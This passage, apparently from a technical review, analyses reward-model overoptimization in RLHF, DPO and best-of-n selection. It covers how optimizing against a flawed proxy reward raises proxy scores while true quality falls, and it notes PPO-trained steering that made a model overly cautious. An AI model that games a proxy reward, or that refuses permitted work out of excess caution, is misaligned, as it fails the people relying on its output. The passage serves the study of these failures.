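Gao and colleagues distinguish random error in the proxy from failures on unfamiliar responses. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. A response whose proxy score is $x$ above average then has an expected gold score above average by

$$x\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

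If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold score, the gold score rises on average by 80% of any gain in proxy score. This noise explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy, but not why it eventually falls. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall mainly to responses unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

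Larger reward models and more labels improved the results. Reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 labeled comparisons. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, which suggests that the reward model, not the policy's capacity, was the main source of overoptimization.

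If developers retrain the reward model on new labels $k$ times during training, the fitted formula predicts an additional gain of $b\,d \ln k$. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and that the distances $d$ add up across rounds. Gao and colleagues left testing the prediction to later work.

These results are strong evidence about optimizing one reward model as a stand-in for another, but weaker evidence about human judgement, because the gold and proxy models have the same architecture and may share errors that people would notice. The gold score measures the general quality of responses to instructions, so its decline doesn't necessarily mean that the responses became dangerous.

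### DPO follows a similar curve

DPO has no proxy score to plot, but it can still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries. They compared DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method that stops increasing the margin on a pair once the margin reaches a fixed value. They ran each method with seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries for 256 prompts with those in the dataset.

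For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, the models often performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference policy and began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the largest model was more robust. IPO reached lower divergences than DPO at the same settings and overoptimized less, which fits the argument that its bounded target limits the policy.

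Rafailov and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these win rates. But a quadratic in $d$, which is the form of the best-of-n formula, had a similar error, so the fit doesn't show that DPO behaves more like reinforcement learning than like best-of-n. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about three percentage points, so it is hard to distinguish such similar curves with these data.

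The study held the data, prompts and starting model fixed within each model size, so it gives a good comparison of the three losses. It did not test reinforcement learning or best-of-n, so the resemblance to reinforcement learning comes from comparing two studies with different tasks, models and judges.

Several other results suggest that DPO loses quality for reasons specific to the method. Within each model size, the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs had no clear relation to the win rate, so a developer can't rely on this accuracy to choose a good checkpoint. Correcting for response length changed the curves but didn't prevent overoptimization. Smaller models and models with a tighter KL budget were more prone to extrapolate from length.

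Rafailov and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on an artificial tree of choices, where they could calculate the probability of every path. They gave it three demonstrations and one preference pair. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto paths that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the pair, and repeated DPO runs differed noticeably. The blind spot described in the previous section can therefore occur without any error in a separate reward model.

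The smaller of Song and co-authors' two DPO models has a KL divergence of 45 nats from the reference model. Best-of-n would need about $10^{20}$ draws per prompt to match even that, so a matched comparison has to use much weaker DPO training.

### BoNBoN and response length

Gui and colleagues compared DPO and IPO with best-of-8 and with BoNBoN, their method for training a model to imitate best-of-n. Their main test used 106,754 dialogues from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. They treated the scores from a separate reward model as the measure of true quality and relabelled the preference pairs to match those scores. All the methods started from the same fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters.

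BoNBoN draws eight responses per prompt and keeps the best and the worst. Supervised training on the best ones alone has the right optimum but barely improved the model. Gui and colleagues therefore add an IPO loss that uses both responses. Under the exact best-of-n distribution, the log ratio of the best response exceeds that of the worst by an average of

$$(n-1)\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

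For $n$ = 8 this is about 18.2 nats, which fixes the IPO coefficient at 0.0275, so developers don't need to search for it. The IPO loss alone can lower the probability of both responses, and in practice this tended to make very long responses more likely. The supervised loss counteracts this by keeping the best responses probable.

BoNBoN reached a high win rate against the reference policy while changing the average response length relatively little. DPO and IPO could reach a similar win rate, but only with settings that nearly doubled the average length. Some DPO and IPO runs used the original dialogues, and others used the same best and worst of eight responses as BoNBoN. The second group shows that the training loss matters even when the data is the same. Training on the sampled responses also worked much better than training on the original pairs, which suggests that off-policy data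 is another cause of the difference.

The estimated KL divergence didn't reflect these differences, and even an exact value wouldn't determine the length of the responses. The formula for best-of-n gives a divergence of 1.20 nats at n = 8. If the reference policy gives long answers 20% of the time, another policy with that divergence could give them 91% of the time. A third could give them just as often as the reference policy but differ from it in tone or facts. A safety test therefore has to measure the behaviour itself.

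Gui and colleagues print some sample responses that concern safety. When a user asked for a list of dirty words, the BoNBoN model briefly declined, while the DPO model gave a confused lecture about the word "dirty". When a user asked about using mirrors to see other poker players' cards, both models refused, but DPO's refusal was longer and gave reasons. A few chosen examples can't establish a rate of harmful answers, but they do show that a model with a high win rate can still give poor answers. For example, when asked whether the world is flat or round, the BoNBoN model began by saying that it is flat "to a great extent".

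The experiment measures how efficiently each method optimizes a known reward. It doesn't test reward hacking, because the same reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. Gui and colleagues suggest that the advantage of online over offline training may be artificial, since BoNBoN does well with responses drawn in advance, but they couldn't check this because they didn't include reinforcement learning in the comparison.

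### When more draws make the answer worse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, by Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, studies overoptimization without any training. Let $r_t(u)$ be the average true reward of responses at proxy quantile $u$. Differentiating the average true reward of best-of-n with respect to $n$ gives

$$\int_0^1 r_t(u)\,(1 + n \ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du$$

The factor $1 + n \ln u$ is positive only for quantiles above $e^{-1/n}$, which is 0.94 when $n = 16$. Increasing $n$ from 16 therefore shifts probability from the lower 94% of responses to the top 6%. This raises the true reward as long as the top responses have a higher weighted average true reward than the lower ones. The true reward peaks at the value of $n$ where the integral reaches zero, which Khalaf and colleagues call the hacking threshold.

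A similar rule applies to the reward tilt, and so to the optimum shared by KL-regularized reinforcement learning and DPO. As $1/\beta$ increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and proxy rewards under the current tilted policy. Lowering $\beta$ therefore raises the average true reward only while that policy's responses with higher proxy rewards still tend to have higher true rewards.

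With the same flawed reward, the reward tilt and best-of-n can produce different true quality even at each method's best setting. Suppose that in the running example only B is a good answer, but the proxy still ranks C highest. Under the reward tilt, B's probability peaks at 0.322 near β = 2.2. Best-of-2 gives B a probability of 0.390 because it reduces the probability of A, the worst-ranked response, more sharply.

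The average true reward can change direction more than once as $n$ increases, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Suppose the true reward is 1 below quantile 0.74, 0 from there to 0.997, 1 from there to 0.99997, and 0 above that. The average is then 0.74 for a single draw, 0.09 at $n$ = 30, 0.91 at $n$ = 3,000 and 0.05 at $n$ = 100,000. The average does have a single peak if the true reward rises and then falls only once as the quantile increases. The theorem also allows the average to keep improving, so it doesn't show that reward hacking is inevitable for every imperfect proxy.

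### Best-of-Poisson and tests of selection rules

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which chooses the number of draws at random. It takes a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one, draws that many responses and returns the best. Averaging the best-of-n density over these random numbers gives, for a response at quantile $u$,

$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

Apart from the slowly changing factor $\mu u + 1$, the Best-of-Poisson density is an exponential tilt by the reward quantile $u$. When Best-of-Poisson and the optimal KL-regularized policy have the same expected quantile, their KL divergences from the reference policy differ by at most 0.007 nats. With $\mu = 3$, or four draws on average, Best-of-Poisson has an expected quantile of 0.772 and a divergence of 0.495 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.494 nats for that quantile. Ordinary best-of-4 has an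 expected quantile of 0.8, and its divergence is about 0.02 nats above the minimum for that quantile.

The result assumes that rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which makes each reward equal to its quantile. Khalaf and colleagues describe Best-of-Poisson as a way to approximate RLHF without training, but the approximation holds only for rewards with that distribution. With other rewards, Best-of-Poisson has the same limitations as best-of-n.

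A synthetic test used 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt, all generated by a Pythia model. By design, the proxy agreed with the true reward except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from roughly 50 draws onward. At 50 draws, ordinary best-of-n returns a response from that top 5% about 92% of the time.

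A more realistic test used 800 prompts, each with 12,600 responses generated by a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, provided the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues trained much smaller proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with either none or 25% of the labels wrong, and repeated each run with four seeds. In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell as $n$ increased, for both best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson. Choosing the right $n$, or the right β for soft best-of-n, avoided the decline. When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best choice was to use the reference policy unchanged.

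This is the cleanest comparison of selection rules, because every rule used the same responses, proxy and true reward, so any difference must come from the rule. It included no trained policy, so it does not measure the effects of training. The proposed tuning method, HedgeTune, also needs true reward scores for a sample of responses. If the safety measure is incomplete, HedgeTune could choose a setting that increases an unmeasured harm.

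### How fast best-of-n can degrade

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that reward errors can do more damage as $n$ grows. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on responses from the reference policy. In their worst case, the expected true reward of best-of-n falls short of a better policy's by at least

$$(1 - e^{-3})\,\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\frac{n}{32}} \approx 0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

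With an error of 0.01, the guaranteed shortfall is 0.017 at $n$ = 100 and 0.17 at $n$ = 10,000. The shortfall grows with $n$ because a small average error can hide a large error on a rare response. A response with a reference probability of $3/n$ appears at least once among $n$ draws more than 95% of the time. Because it's rare, the reward model can overrate it by up to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n/3}$ without exceeding the allowed average error. If rewards are bounded, this growth stops once the error reaches the full range of the reward.

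By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the responses that best-of-n returns is at most $\varepsilon\, n/\sqrt{2n-1}$, which grows roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ and is about $7.1\varepsilon$ for best-of-100. For a reward tilt with normally distributed proxy rewards, the corresponding limit is $\varepsilon$ times the exponential of the KL divergence, or about $37\varepsilon$ at the same divergence as best-of-100. The worst-case error is therefore smaller for best-of-n than for the tilt it approximates, though neither limit predicts how a typical reward model will behave.

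### Direct comparisons of safety

Few experiments compare the methods on safety, and their controls are weaker. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trains models toward and away from a preference, then steers a model with the difference between their weights, called a preference vector. It compares DPO and PPO as the training method. The PPO vectors balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than the DPO vectors but tended to make the model too cautious. The comparison did not match KL divergence or proxy reward, so the extra caution could simply reflect stronger steering.

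The researchers also repeated training with three seeds on Llama 3.1 8B and measured the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For the combined helpfulness vector, the similarity was 0.999 with DPO and 0.257 with PPO. They suggest that PPO is more sensitive to noise in the reward. The random sampling in PPO training may also contribute. PPO's weight changes were therefore less repeatable, but networks with different weights can still give similar answers, so the low similarity doesn't show that one PPO run was much less safe than another.

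*Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (2025) reports higher reward scores with GRPO at three model sizes, and gives an example in which the trained model refuses a harmful request about cybersecurity. The researchers lacked the resources for a full comparison with PPO or DPO. They expect PPO with the same reward model to eventually reach a similar score, which is plausible but untested. Even equal scores wouldn't establish equal safety, since a flaw in the reward model would affect both training and evaluation.

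The tests by Shi and co-authors, described earlier, are better suited to separating causes, but they measured only an average harmlessness score and didn't include best-of-n.

None of these safety experiments compares reinforcement learning, DPO and best-of-n with the same reward and at the same KL divergence, so they can't show that one method is inherently safer or what caused any difference in harmful output.

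A better test could use existing data, which includes 12,600 scored responses per prompt. Researchers can approximate the reward tilt by weighting each response by exp(reward/β). If rewards are roughly normal, the weighted sample is equivalent to about 230 independent responses per prompt at a KL divergence of 2 nats, but only about nine at 3.6 nats, so the test would have to stay at fairly low divergence. Human raters could label the responses for harm, and researchers could then calculate the harm rates of best-of-n and the tilt at equal KL divergence. They could also train policies with reinforcement learning and DPO to the same divergence, using the same labels, to measure how much training adds to the difference.
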